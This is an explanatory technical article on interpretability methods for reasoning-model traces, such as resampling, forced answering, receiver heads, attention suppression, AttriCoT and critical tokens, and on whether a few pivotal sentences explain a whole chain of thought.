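# Does understanding a few important tokens of a reasoning trace amount to understanding the whole trace?

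## What would it mean to understand a reasoning trace?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words, and it reads much like a person's working notes, with plans, calculations, second thoughts and checks. Several research groups have found that a small share of a trace has most of the measurable influence on the answer. Whether understanding those few passages amounts to understanding the whole trace depends partly on how a model produces a trace and partly on what counts as understanding.

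### How a model writes a trace

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. Given all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the whole procedure starts again on a text that is one token longer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

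$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k),$$

where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ rounds, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model (including the random draw) and $\oplus$ means "append".

Only the text needs to pass from one round to the next. Real systems also store the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to the probabilities, but only to save work, since the network could recompute them from the text. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in front of a whiteboard who can add one word every ten seconds and then loses all memory. The person would write down intermediate results, leave out most of the thinking behind them, and perhaps use a private shorthand. Each line of the trace is therefore part of the input from which the model produces later lines.

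The draw is random by design, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. The routine divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 91% and 9% at temperature 0.6, and at temperatures close to zero the likelier token is almost always chosen. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 0.6 throughout. At that setting, the less likely token in the example is still chosen about once in eleven draws, and a trace contains thousands of draws.

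One unlikely draw can matter a good deal. The author of a LessWrong post, *Token-Level Forking Paths in Reasoning Traces: Some Examples*, froze a model's trace at one token after another and let the model finish 20 times from each point. On one multiple-choice question the model had roughly a 30% chance of a correct answer until it wrote down that something lay "anterior and lateral" to a certain muscle. After that the chance was about 80%. The token "anterior" had had a 14% probability of coming up. (The author picked this example by hand, and 20 samples leave an error of some 15 percentage points either way.)

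The same prompt yields many different traces, and often different answers. Bogdan and colleagues used this variability by choosing ten problems that their model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and taking one correct and one incorrect trace for each. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes the same variability in more recent models on AIME, a difficult high-school competition.

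A prefix is the trace from its start up to a given point. A rollout is one continuation by the model from a prefix to a final answer. Resampling means drawing many rollouts from the same prefix and counting their answers to estimate the answer distribution, which is the probability of each possible final answer given that prefix. A step is one sentence, unless a study divides its traces differently. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also works with sentences, and Bogdan and Macar, in a post presenting *Thought Anchors*, explain that this is practical because a trace usually has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. A step is pivotal if the answer distribution after it differs sharply from the one before it.

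### Entropy and KL divergence

"Differs sharply" needs a number. Information theory offers two that come up constantly in this literature.

Entropy measures how unsettled the outcome is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_a P(a)\,\log_2 P(a),$$

where the sum runs over the possible answers $a$. If half of the rollouts from a prefix end in answer A and half in answer B, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If 90% end in A, it is 0.47 bits, and if all of them do, it is zero. The formula works equally well for the next token, and *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) lists several studies in which the choice of token at a high-entropy position altered the later reasoning and the final answer.

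Entropy alone can miss a large change. Suppose a step turns a 90/10 split between A and B into a 10/90 split. The entropy is 0.47 bits before and 0.47 bits after, yet the likely answer has flipped. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, catches this because it compares two distributions answer by answer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence is 2.54 bits for the flip and zero for two identical distributions. It depends on the order of the distributions. With a 50/50 split as $P$ and a 90/10 split as $Q$, it is 0.74 bits, but swapping them gives 0.53 bits. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution without the step first and the distribution with it second, so a study that used the reverse order would report different numbers for the same trace.

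### Prediction, contrast and computation

Understanding a trace could mean at least three things, and someone can achieve some of them without the others.

The least demanding kind of understanding is prediction, which means naming the final answer given some or all of the trace. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to guess the final answer from a prefix of the trace. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the probe could often guess the answer well before the text indicated a conclusion. This happened less often on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to detect whether a model was going to call an external tool, and in some cases the probe succeeded before the model had written any reasoning tokens.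 Such a probe can predict the outcome very well without showing how the model reaches it.

A contrastive explanation explains why a model gave one answer rather than another. This requires knowing what else could have followed from the same prefix, which a single trace doesn't show. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In a long solution to a geometry problem, a model stopped twice to look for its own mistake, in much the same words. The first check didn't change the model's chance of reaching the correct answer it eventually gave. The second uncovered a sign error in the position of a point and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. With these figures, we can explain that the model reached the correct answer because it caught the sign error, and that its chance of doing so would otherwise have been close to even.

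An account of the computation must also explain how the network got from each prefix to the next piece of text, including all the text that made no difference to the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and raises the question of whether the steps a model writes out are the steps it took.

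A bit of arithmetic, adapted from Levy and colleagues, shows how far prediction and computation can come apart. The Catalan numbers are a sequence that turns up in counting problems; it begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Suppose a program writes one number per round and, when someone asks for the sixth, produces the trace 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then the answer 42. Anyone with a table of the sequence can predict the 42. But how did the program get it? It may have multiplied the earlier numbers in pairs and added the products:

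$$1\times14 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 14\times1 = 42.$$

It may instead have used only the last number, multiplying it by a factor that depends on the position in the sequence. Here the factor is 3, and 14 × 3 = 42. Or it may have had the same table. The trace is identical in all of these cases, so telling them apart requires changing it. If the 5 is changed to a 6, the pairing rule gives 44, while the other methods still give 42.

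Levy and colleagues add a more misleading variant, a program that adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads. Its trace would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and it would still report 42. Real traces usually contain more information than a list of numbers, since a model tends to name the method it is about to use. Even so, a line such as "4 × 30 = 120" does not show how the network multiplied.

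### The optimistic view

The optimistic view holds that a few pivotal steps have most of the influence on the outcome, and that understanding those steps is enough to understand the trace.

We can measure whether a few steps have most of the influence on the answer, but even if they do, it doesn't follow that understanding them is enough to understand the trace. A step can determine which answer the model will reach and leave all the work of deriving it to later steps. Those later steps barely change the answer distribution, because the model carries them out reliably once it has started, but it could not reach the answer without them. Whether a few steps are enough also depends on the kind of understanding one wants. They may well be enough to predict the answer, and they are the obvious place to look for why the model gave that answer rather than another. They are less likely to be enough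 for an account of the computation, because they leave out most of the text.

A trace may not have a single set of important tokens. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) gives two scores to each token in a three-step solution to a grade-school word problem that comes down to 4 × 30 = 120. The necessity score measures how much the computation over the full trace depends on a token, and it was highest on the numbers 4, 30 and 120. The sufficiency score measures how much a token's internal state helps when the model has no trace to work from, and it was also high on words about buying and spending. Even in this simple trace, the two sets of high-scoring tokens overlapped only in part.

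Neel Nanda, who supervised the work on *Thought Anchors*, had raised a related question early in 2025. When a model thinks for a long time about a hard problem and finally finds the key idea, did it just "get lucky", with every line "another roll of the dice", or was it making steady progress? These two pictures imply different curves. Say that each line has a 2% chance of hitting on the idea and that the model has room for 50 lines. Its chance of success is 64% at the start. After 25 lines without a hit it has sunk to 40%, and when the idea turns up it leaps to nearly 100%, provided the rest is routine. With steady progress the chance creeps upwards line by line and there is no leap to find. Concentrated influence is therefore just what luck would produce. But then somebody who had found the pivotal step would still be unable to say why it came in line 26 and not in line 40, because on this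 picture there is no reason beyond the draw. (Neither picture fits the cases in which a probe can read off the outcome before the reasoning starts.)

The optimistic view is appealing because studying a handful of sentences would be much easier than studying a whole trace. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Du and colleagues split their traces at blank lines and counted hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand, when their models ran in thinking mode. In a user study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), many participants who had to diagnose errors found the traces too long, repetitive and badly organised, and some could not follow the reasoning from premises to conclusions. Long traces also take a lot of computation to measure. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences takes 14,400 rollouts, and going token by token would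 take over 420,000.

The view also fits common practice in interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. Bogdan and colleagues describe splitting a model into smaller parts that can be analysed separately as a core step in many of the field's strategies. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses circuit tracing, a method for finding the internal steps that lead from a particular prompt to a particular response.

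Few people, if any, assert the strong form of the optimistic view in print. The wording of Bogdan and colleagues comes close. They define thought anchors as critical steps that guide the rest of the trace. In their post, Bogdan and Macar describe pivot points that "determine downstream reasoning and the final outcome" and suggest that people debugging a trace concentrate on the sentences with the highest measured impact. They firmly claim that influence is concentrated in a few sentences, but they are more careful about whether understanding those sentences is enough. They expect that understanding thought anchors will be critical for interpreting reasoning models, which implies that it is necessary, not that it is sufficient. They also call the work preliminary and say they have not solved the problem of sentences that would have appeared anyway by another route.

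Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, come closest to holding both claims. They deleted steps from finished traces and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. On average they could remove 46% of the steps, and the answer stayed the same in 86% of cases. The three most necessary steps accounted for 65% of the total necessity they measured. But their traces were short, averaging between 8 and 14 steps on most of the benchmarks, so three steps already made up between a fifth and two fifths of the trace. They also describe their goal as "behavioral rather than mechanistic", so their claim of sufficiency covers the model's answer but not its computation.

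Some of the evidence against the strong form comes from the *Thought Anchors* researchers. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) found that when a hint in the prompt sways a model's answer, the effect builds gradually over the trace, with "no single pivot point".

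## How is the influence of a single step measured?

Bogdan and colleagues measured influence in several ways on the same 20 traces, the paired correct and incorrect solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mentioned earlier. The ten problems come from MATH, a collection of competition problems that range widely in difficulty. The measures differ mainly in how much of a trace the model has to rewrite. Forced answering cuts off everything after a step, while resampling has the model write everything after it again. Two other methods use the network's attention and leave the text unchanged. They drew 100 rollouts per sentence, and repeated the resampling with a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, finding similar patterns.

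GPT-4o also labeled each sentence by its function. Of the sentences, 32.7% were calculations, 20.1% recalled a fact or formula, 15.5% were planning, and 14.0% were "uncertainty management", which covers doubt, re-evaluation and backtracking. Many of the paper's claims are about averages over these types, but the labels are rough. In one trace, GPT-4o labeled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as planning, although the sentence explains a discrepancy.

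### Forced answering

The oldest of these methods is forced answering. The experimenter cuts the trace after step $i$, adds a phrase that calls for the final answer, and records what the model answers. Call the resulting distribution of answers $F_i$. The importance of step $i$ is then the change from the cut just before it to the cut just after it:

$$\text{forced}_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F_{i-1}\,\|\,F_i).$$

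*Reasoning Theater*, which credits earlier work by Lanham and colleagues (2023), used the method on multiple-choice questions. The method needs no sampling there because the experimenter can read the probabilities of the letters A to D directly from the network's output.

The method works well when the model could give some answer at any point in the trace. In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz describe a five-day student project on invented criminal cases. They inserted the string "VERDICT:" after each sentence of a trace and compared the model's scores for "innocent" and "guilty". In a drugs case, the scores shifted sharply towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity and the paraphernalia, then back towards neutral after the next sentence, which gave the defendant's explanation. In some traces the favoured verdict changed partway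 through, and the scores could still shift noticeably in the last few sentences.

In a mathematics problem, by contrast, a model that has just chosen a method doesn't yet have a number to report. Forced answering keeps the text up to the cut and allows no further written reasoning, so it measures how well the model can answer from what it has already written. If a necessary calculation always comes late, forced accuracy stays low at every earlier step, including the step that led the model to do the calculation.

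### Resampling and the filter for meaning

Resampling keeps the prefix and lets the model finish. Let $P_i$ be the answer distribution over rollouts from the prefix that ends with step $i$. Rollouts from the prefix that ends one step earlier begin with a new sentence $T_i$ in place of the original $S_i$ and then continue freely. Resampling importance compares the two distributions:

$$\text{resampling}_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{i-1}\,\|\,P_i).$$

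The rollouts that keep step $i$ also replace step $i+1$, so each set is used twice and 100 rollouts per sentence are enough.

The difficulty is that the model often writes the same thing again. If $T_i$ is "So that gives 20 bits" and $S_i$ was "That makes 20 bits", the rollout doesn't tell us what would have happened without the step. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the rollouts in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$:

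$$\text{counterfactual}_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{i-1}(\,\cdot \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,P_i\big).$$

Bogdan and colleagues used a small language model to turn the original sentence and its replacement into lists of 384 numbers. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and counted the replacement as different if the similarity was below 0.8.

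An invented example shows how much the filter can matter. Suppose that 90% of rollouts that keep a step end in answer A. When the model rewrites the step, it says the same thing in 80 of 100 rollouts, and 90% of those also end in A. In the other 20 it says something else, and only 30% end in A. Over all 100 rollouts the share of A is 78%, so resampling importance is only 0.09 bits. Counterfactual importance compares 30% with 90% and comes to 1.49 bits. (An appendix to the paper warns that resampling may overestimate steps the model tends to repeat. In this example it underestimates the step, and it will do so whenever the repeated versions lead to the same answers as the original. An overestimate would have to come from something else, such as sampling noise.)

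The filter has drawbacks. The estimate in the example depends on 20 rollouts instead of 100, and the researchers warn that it becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten. They set the threshold at 0.8 because that was the median similarity in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different by construction. The filter also checks only one sentence, so it can't detect when the model writes the missing content two sentences later. Macar and colleagues later built a stricter measure to address this problem.

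Rollouts can also show how one step affects another. Bogdan and colleagues calculated the share of rollouts containing a sentence similar to $S_j$ when the model kept $S_i$, then subtracted the share when it replaced $S_i$. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made a later sentence about going through each step again 32 percentage points more likely. An earlier sentence that added up the 4s made a recheck of the hundreds place 22 points less likely. That sum was wrong because it counted 48 pages ending in 4 instead of 49. The model didn't find this mistake when it rechecked its work, and it answered 89 instead of 90.

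### Why calculations rank high on one measure and low on the other

Under forced answering, calculations score highest among the common sentence types. Under counterfactual importance, planning and uncertainty management score higher than calculations and recalled facts. Both measures use the same model and traces, so the difference must come from what happens after the step.

Suppose a model could solve a problem by a sound method or a faulty one, and it states its choice in sentence 10. Sentences 11 to 39 carry out the method, and sentence 40 states the result. With resampling, the chance of a correct answer might be 50% before sentence 10 and 95% after it, because the model almost always completes the sound method after choosing it. The calculations can then raise that chance only slightly. With forced answering, the model has no result to report after sentence 10, so accuracy barely changes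 until the calculations are nearly complete.

The resampled sentences support this explanation. When the model rewrote a calculation, it usually produced another calculation, relatively often with similar content. Planning sentences changed in meaning more often, and many became a different type of sentence. Forced answering shows when the answer becomes available from the text, while counterfactual importance shows where the model could have gone another way. A contrastive explanation needs counterfactual importance, but an account of the computation must also include what forced answering finds.

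The high rank of planning sentences may also be specific to mathematics. JeaniceK and colleagues resampled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's traces on the 18 legal cases with the least consistent verdicts. They also found sentences with an unusually large effect, but most of these restated facts of the case. They suspect that a legal judgment depends on bringing many facts together, while a mathematical solution depends on choosing an order of steps. This was a small student project, but its result is a reason not to assume that plans matter most in all reasoning traces.

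### Receiver heads

The attention methods need access to the network's insides. An attention head is a component that, for each token, distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it and mixes in information from them in those proportions. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads. Bogdan and colleagues averaged the weights over tokens to get $a_{j,i}$, the attention that a later sentence $j$ gives to an earlier sentence $i$. For each head, they then averaged over all later sentences except the nearest four:

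$$v_i = \frac{1}{M-i-4}\sum_{j=i+5}^{M} a_{j,i},$$

where $M$ is the number of sentences. Leaving out the neighbours keeps the score from measuring mere closeness.

Some heads spread their attention widely, and others concentrate it on a handful of sentences. Kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values lie far from the rest, separates the two kinds:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2\right)^2},$$

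where $n$ is the number of sentences scored and $\bar v$ is their mean. If half of 100 sentences have one score and half another, $K$ is 1. If 99 have the same score and a single sentence has a higher one, $K$ is 98. The heads with the highest kurtosis are the receiver heads, and a sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets through them. The number of heads in this average varied between analyses, from 16 to 64. For the Llama model, the researchers used 64 because the differences between sentence types were clearer that way.

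These heads attended more to sentences that plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work than to sentences that calculate or recall facts. This matches the counterfactual importance results for planning and uncertainty, but not for checking, which has comparatively low counterfactual importance.

This method doesn't change the trace, so it can't show by itself that the attention matters. Bogdan and colleagues tested this by switching off heads on 32 problems, which the intact model answered correctly 64.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 27.7% when they removed the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, more than a quarter of the total, and to 37.3% when they instead removed 512 other heads from the same layers. The difference was statistically significant, but there was no clear difference when they removed only 256 heads. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads,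 although most of the drop in accuracy came from losing so many heads of any kind. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it receives. Each token distributes a total weight of 1, so a sentence late in a trace shares that weight with more text, but the tokens after it are closer to it. Bogdan and colleagues knew of both effects and corrected for them only by leaving out the nearest four sentences.

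### Suppressing attention to one sentence

To look for causes, Bogdan and colleagues set all attention to one sentence to zero, in every head and layer, and ran the network over the otherwise unchanged trace. At each token of a later sentence, they compared the probabilities for the next token with and without the suppression. The effect of sentence $i$ on sentence $j$ is the average of the logarithm of the KL divergence over the tokens of sentence $j$:

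$$\text{suppression}_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{k \in S_j} \log D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k\,\|\,q_k^{-i}),$$

where $q_k$ is the usual distribution at token $k$ and $q_k^{-i}$ is the one without access to sentence $i$.

The model writes nothing new during suppression, so everything between the two sentences stays the same. If sentence 10 affects sentence 40 by making the model write sentence 20, suppression leaves sentence 20 in place and measures only the direct effect of sentence 10. Resampling counts the indirect effect too. Suppression also makes the network process an input that never occurs in normal use, which the researchers list as a limitation.

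A large effect may not reflect reasoning, either. JeaniceK and colleagues, who deleted sentences instead of suppressing attention to them, found a strong link between two sentences 16 apart in the drugs case. Both contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". They point out that the network may simply have copied a phrase, which some attention heads are known to do.

### The number of bits in hexadecimal 66666

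The paper's case study applies all of these methods to one short problem, which is to find how many binary digits (bits) the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, so the obvious answer is 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and leading zeros don't count.

The model reached an answer of 20 bits in sentence 8 and repeated it in sentence 11. In sentence 12 it wrote that it should make sure, perhaps by checking for a leading zero. In sentence 13 it proposed calculating the value in decimal and finding how many bits that needs. It then obtained 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and so needs 19 bits. It noted the conflict with 20, repeated its arithmetic, and eventually explained the difference by the leading zero.

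Resampling gives sentence 13 the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose steeply at sentence 13. A reader might well have chosen sentence 12, since it names what makes 20 wrong. Bogdan and Macar use this trace to show that reading alone can fail to find the most important sentence. One alternative the model wrote to sentence 13 began by converting the first digit to 0110. This showed the leading zero, but the rollout still ended in a wrong answer.

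Another alternative was to convert the number to decimal first, which is the original plan reworded, and it led to the correct answer. The filter for meaning should discard it, but whether it does depends on how similar the two lists of numbers are.

Forced answering misses the turn at sentence 13, where its accuracy is zero. At that point, the only answer in the text is 20, and the decimal calculation has not started.

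The receiver heads highlight other sentences. Bogdan and Macar's examples, which do not include sentence 13, are sentence 20, which starts the decimal calculation; 34, which introduces the formula for the number of bits; 42, which refers back to the earlier answer of 20; 46, which starts the recheck; 59, which confirms the arithmetic; and 64, which returns to the conflict. These sentences divide the trace much as headings would.

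Attention suppression links sentence 12 to sentence 43, which restates the new answer of 19, and to sentence 66, which explains the conflict. It also links the decimal result in sentence 32 to the decision in sentence 46 to recheck it and to the confirmation in sentence 59. Two of the strongest links in the trace start at sentence 12, even though that sentence did not raise the expected accuracy.

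Bogdan and Macar's own suppression results don't support their claim that "all downstream sentences' contents are determined by" sentence 13. The model could notice a conflict only because it had already written down 20, and the later sentences about that conflict depend on the text before sentence 13 as well as on the decimal calculation. Sentence 13 explains better than any other sentence why the model got 19 rather than 20, but someone who knew only that sentence would not know why about half of the 74 sentences in the published transcript are about a conflict.

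### Do the methods converge?

*Thought Anchors* mentions "convergence across our methods" in its abstract and reports rank correlations between the methods. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Compared over | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling | all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling | pairs close together in the trace | 0.34 |
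| Receiver heads and resampling | single sentences | 0.22 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | single sentences | 0.19 |

These correlations are weak but consistent. The one between receiver heads and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, which would be very unlikely if the measures were unrelated. There is also good reason not to expect high correlations, since resampling includes indirect effects and suppression doesn't, and noise in either measure lowers the correlation. However, closeness between sentences could raise the correlations, because neighbouring sentences tend to affect each other most on any measure.

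These correlations are too low for someone who wants to find a few pivotal steps and study only those. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 gives a sentence in the top tenth on one measure a little under a one in five chance of being in the top tenth on the other, compared with one in ten if the measures were unrelated. "Convergence" fairly describes the finding that planning and uncertainty sentences score highly on both resampling and attention when averaged by type, but it is too strong a word for individual sentences, as the case study illustrates.

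The word seems to have misled some readers. JeaniceK and colleagues describe the original correlations as high and contrast them with their own impression of very little overlap. In their data, the correlation between attention and resampling importance was 0.23, about the same as in the original, and most of the influential sentences received less attention than average. (They used ordinary attention rather than receiver heads for this comparison, and different models for resampling and masking, so they could not check the other correlations.)

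Receiver-head scores take little compute, and other researchers have started to use them alone. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) calls the highest-scoring sentences in traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B thought anchors, without resampling to see whether they change the answer. The original definition instead requires a large effect on the distribution of answers. Because the two measures are only weakly correlated, they will often select different sentences.

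### AttriCoT

Suppression and deletion usually remove one sentence at a time, which works badly when a trace repeats itself. In the hexadecimal trace, sentence 32 gives the sum 419,430 and sentence 33 repeats it. If we delete either sentence, the model can still read the number in the other. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports, as a negative result, that interventions on single steps gave little insight into which steps were important, apparently because the model could recover the correct answer from the rest. JeaniceK and colleagues had the same problem when they hid facts stated in the indictment. This mostly affected the sentences that restated those facts, and the students concluded that they would have to hide the restatements too.

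Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer a framework that can combine different deletions. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt, the trace and the final answer into units, usually paragraphs. It deletes units, runs the model over the remaining text, and records how probable each original unit still is. For unit $t$, it then fits a linear model:

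$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log P(y_t \mid \text{earlier units kept}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,I_\tau.$$

The left side is the average log probability per token of the text $y_t$ that the model wrote. $I_\tau$ is 1 if earlier unit $\tau$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the importance of unit $\tau$ for unit $t$. Estimating these coefficients for every $t$ gives a table of influences between all pairs of units.

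AttriCoT differs from the suppression method in *Thought Anchors* in both how it combines deletions and what it measures. The suppression method uses KL divergence, which covers every token the model might have written, while AttriCoT considers only the token it did write. Suppose a model chose "so", which had a probability of 50%, over "thus" at 40% and "hence" at 10%. If a deletion swaps the probabilities of "thus" and "hence", the KL divergence is 0.6 bits, but AttriCoT records no effect because the probability of "so" hasn't changed. AttriCoT is therefore better suited to explaining why this particular text appeared than to finding out what else the model might have said.

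In its default form, however, AttriCoT also leaves out one unit at a time. The regression then has as many distinct observations as unknowns, so $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is just the log probability of unit $t$ with everything in place minus its log probability without unit $\tau$. The linear model adds something to this subtraction only when there are more observations. A variant called AttriCoT-2x provides them by doubling the number of runs and deleting two randomly chosen units in each extra run.

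In the repeated-number example, suppose that deleting sentence 32 or sentence 33 alone lowers the log probability of a later sentence by 0.1, and deleting both lowers it by 2.0. Single deletions give each sentence an importance of 0.1, which understates how much the later sentence depends on the number. A regression on these two sentences that includes the double deletion gives each an importance of 1.0, which reflects the later sentence's dependence on the pair. But because the regression adds separate contributions, it cannot represent the fact that either sentence is enough without the other. Wei and colleagues name the limited expressiveness of linear equations as a weakness and mention that other models could replace them.

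AttriCoT was tested on four open-weight models and five sets of questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic. For each unit, the test deleted up to 20% of the earlier units in order of measured importance and recorded how far the unit's log probability fell, with a larger fall meaning a better ranking. On grade-school word problems with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the default AttriCoT scored 216.7. An adaptation of the *Thought Anchors* method scored 169.5 when it followed that paper's description and 181.8 when it followed the original code, which omits the logarithm. AttriCoT also scored higher in almost every other comparison, though the older method was marginally ahead on logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B. The test favours AttriCoT because it scores rankings by the same drop in log probability that AttriCoT estimates.

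The double deletions raised the score only from 216.7 to 218.6, less than 1%. One likely reason is that they cover so few pairs. A text of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and AttriCoT-2x deletes 100 of them, so a given pair of sentences that repeat each other has about a 2% chance of being in the sample.

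## Is influence concentrated in a few tokens or sentences?

Researchers began searching for decisive tokens in 2024 in ordinary language models, which write a few lines of reasoning before the answer when prompted. They have since looked for them in the training of reasoning models, in comparisons between a weak and a strong model, and in how a model's confidence grows over a trace. They keep finding that a minority of tokens or sentences stands out, but their methods measure different things and don't always pick out the same minority.

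### Forking tokens and critical tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, asked whether replacing one token with another that the model could plausibly have chosen can change the answer. They had GPT-3.5 write one response to each question. At every position in the response, they took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the results by the model's probabilities to get an answer distribution for each position. This meant sampling about a million tokens per response, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

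They then measured how far the distribution at each token had moved from the one at the start, and fitted a statistical model that allows abrupt breaks. They counted a response as having a break if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as none.

| Task | Responses with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
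| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Multiple-choice word problems | 30% |
| Questions that chain several facts together | 32% |
| Multiple-choice general knowledge | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

The average is 29%. In most of the other responses, the model favoured one answer from beginning to end, so there was no turning point to find.

Some decisive tokens are easy to understand. One question asked for an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, became by far the most likely answer. Other decisive tokens are opaque. In one word problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by", although the parenthesis only held information that the solution didn't need. Someone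 could know that this token was decisive and still have no idea why.

A second analysis asked how likely a response was to get to its end without a detour. Let $h_t$ be the total probability, at token $t$, of alternatives that would shift the answer distribution by more than a set amount. The chance of avoiding all of them is

$$S = \prod_t (1-h_t).$$

(The paper prints the formula as 1 minus the product of the $h_t$, which would stay close to 1. The published curves fall, as they should under the standard formula.) The average $S$ for each task lay between 13% and 33%. Small risks are enough to produce values this low. For example, a 1% risk at each of 150 tokens gives an $S$ of 22%. Bigelow and colleagues saw sharp drops at a few tokens, but in most cases the risk built up slowly. So a response may have one visible turning point even though the chances of a different outcome are spread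 over its whole length.

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took 100 incorrect solutions to MATH problems and 100 to GSM8K problems, and sampled 64 rollouts after every token. They defined the critical token as the first token after which no rollout is correct and the share of correct rollouts stays below 5% for all later tokens. They found one in every MATH solution and in 99 of the GSM8K solutions. In one solution, the critical token was "owed", and the model did much better when it wrote "paid" instead.

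Finding such a token almost everywhere is not very surprising, because a solution that ends in a wrong answer must at some point lose its last real chance of a right one. The definition picks out that point whether the chance fell suddenly or gradually over many lines. When the researchers barred the critical token and made the model choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded. This is a better test, and it shows that the choice at that position clearly mattered. However, if the model would choose the critical token 90% of the time, its chance of success just before that token is only about 3%, so the fall to zero is hardly visible. Such a token has high counterfactual importance but low resampling importance.

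In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, the critical token was not the error that human annotators had marked. In 31 of the 100 MATH solutions, the critical token came after the marked error, so the model could still have recovered from that error. In 56, it came before, so the model already had practically no chance of reaching the right answer when it made the marked error.

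The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small language model from Microsoft, turned the idea into a training method called pivotal token search. The search estimates the chance of success at both ends of a stretch of text, splits the stretch if the two differ sharply, and repeats this on the pieces until it has isolated single tokens. This takes less computation than sampling after every token, but it can miss changes that cancel out, such as a rise from 50% to 90% and a fall back to 50% within one stretch. The search is therefore guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves almost steadily in one direction. Each token found yields a training example that teaches the model to prefer a continuation that raises the chance of success over one that lowers it.

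All of this work is about where outcomes diverge, which is the first thing a contrastive explanation needs. But the rollouts don't show why "owed" led the model to reason incorrectly.

### Training on the most uncertain fifth

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual way of training a model to reason, provides a different kind of evidence. The model writes many solutions, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of incorrect ones less likely. In the most common version, every token in a solution gets the same credit. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that "Let" and "=" get as much credit as the step that decides the argument.

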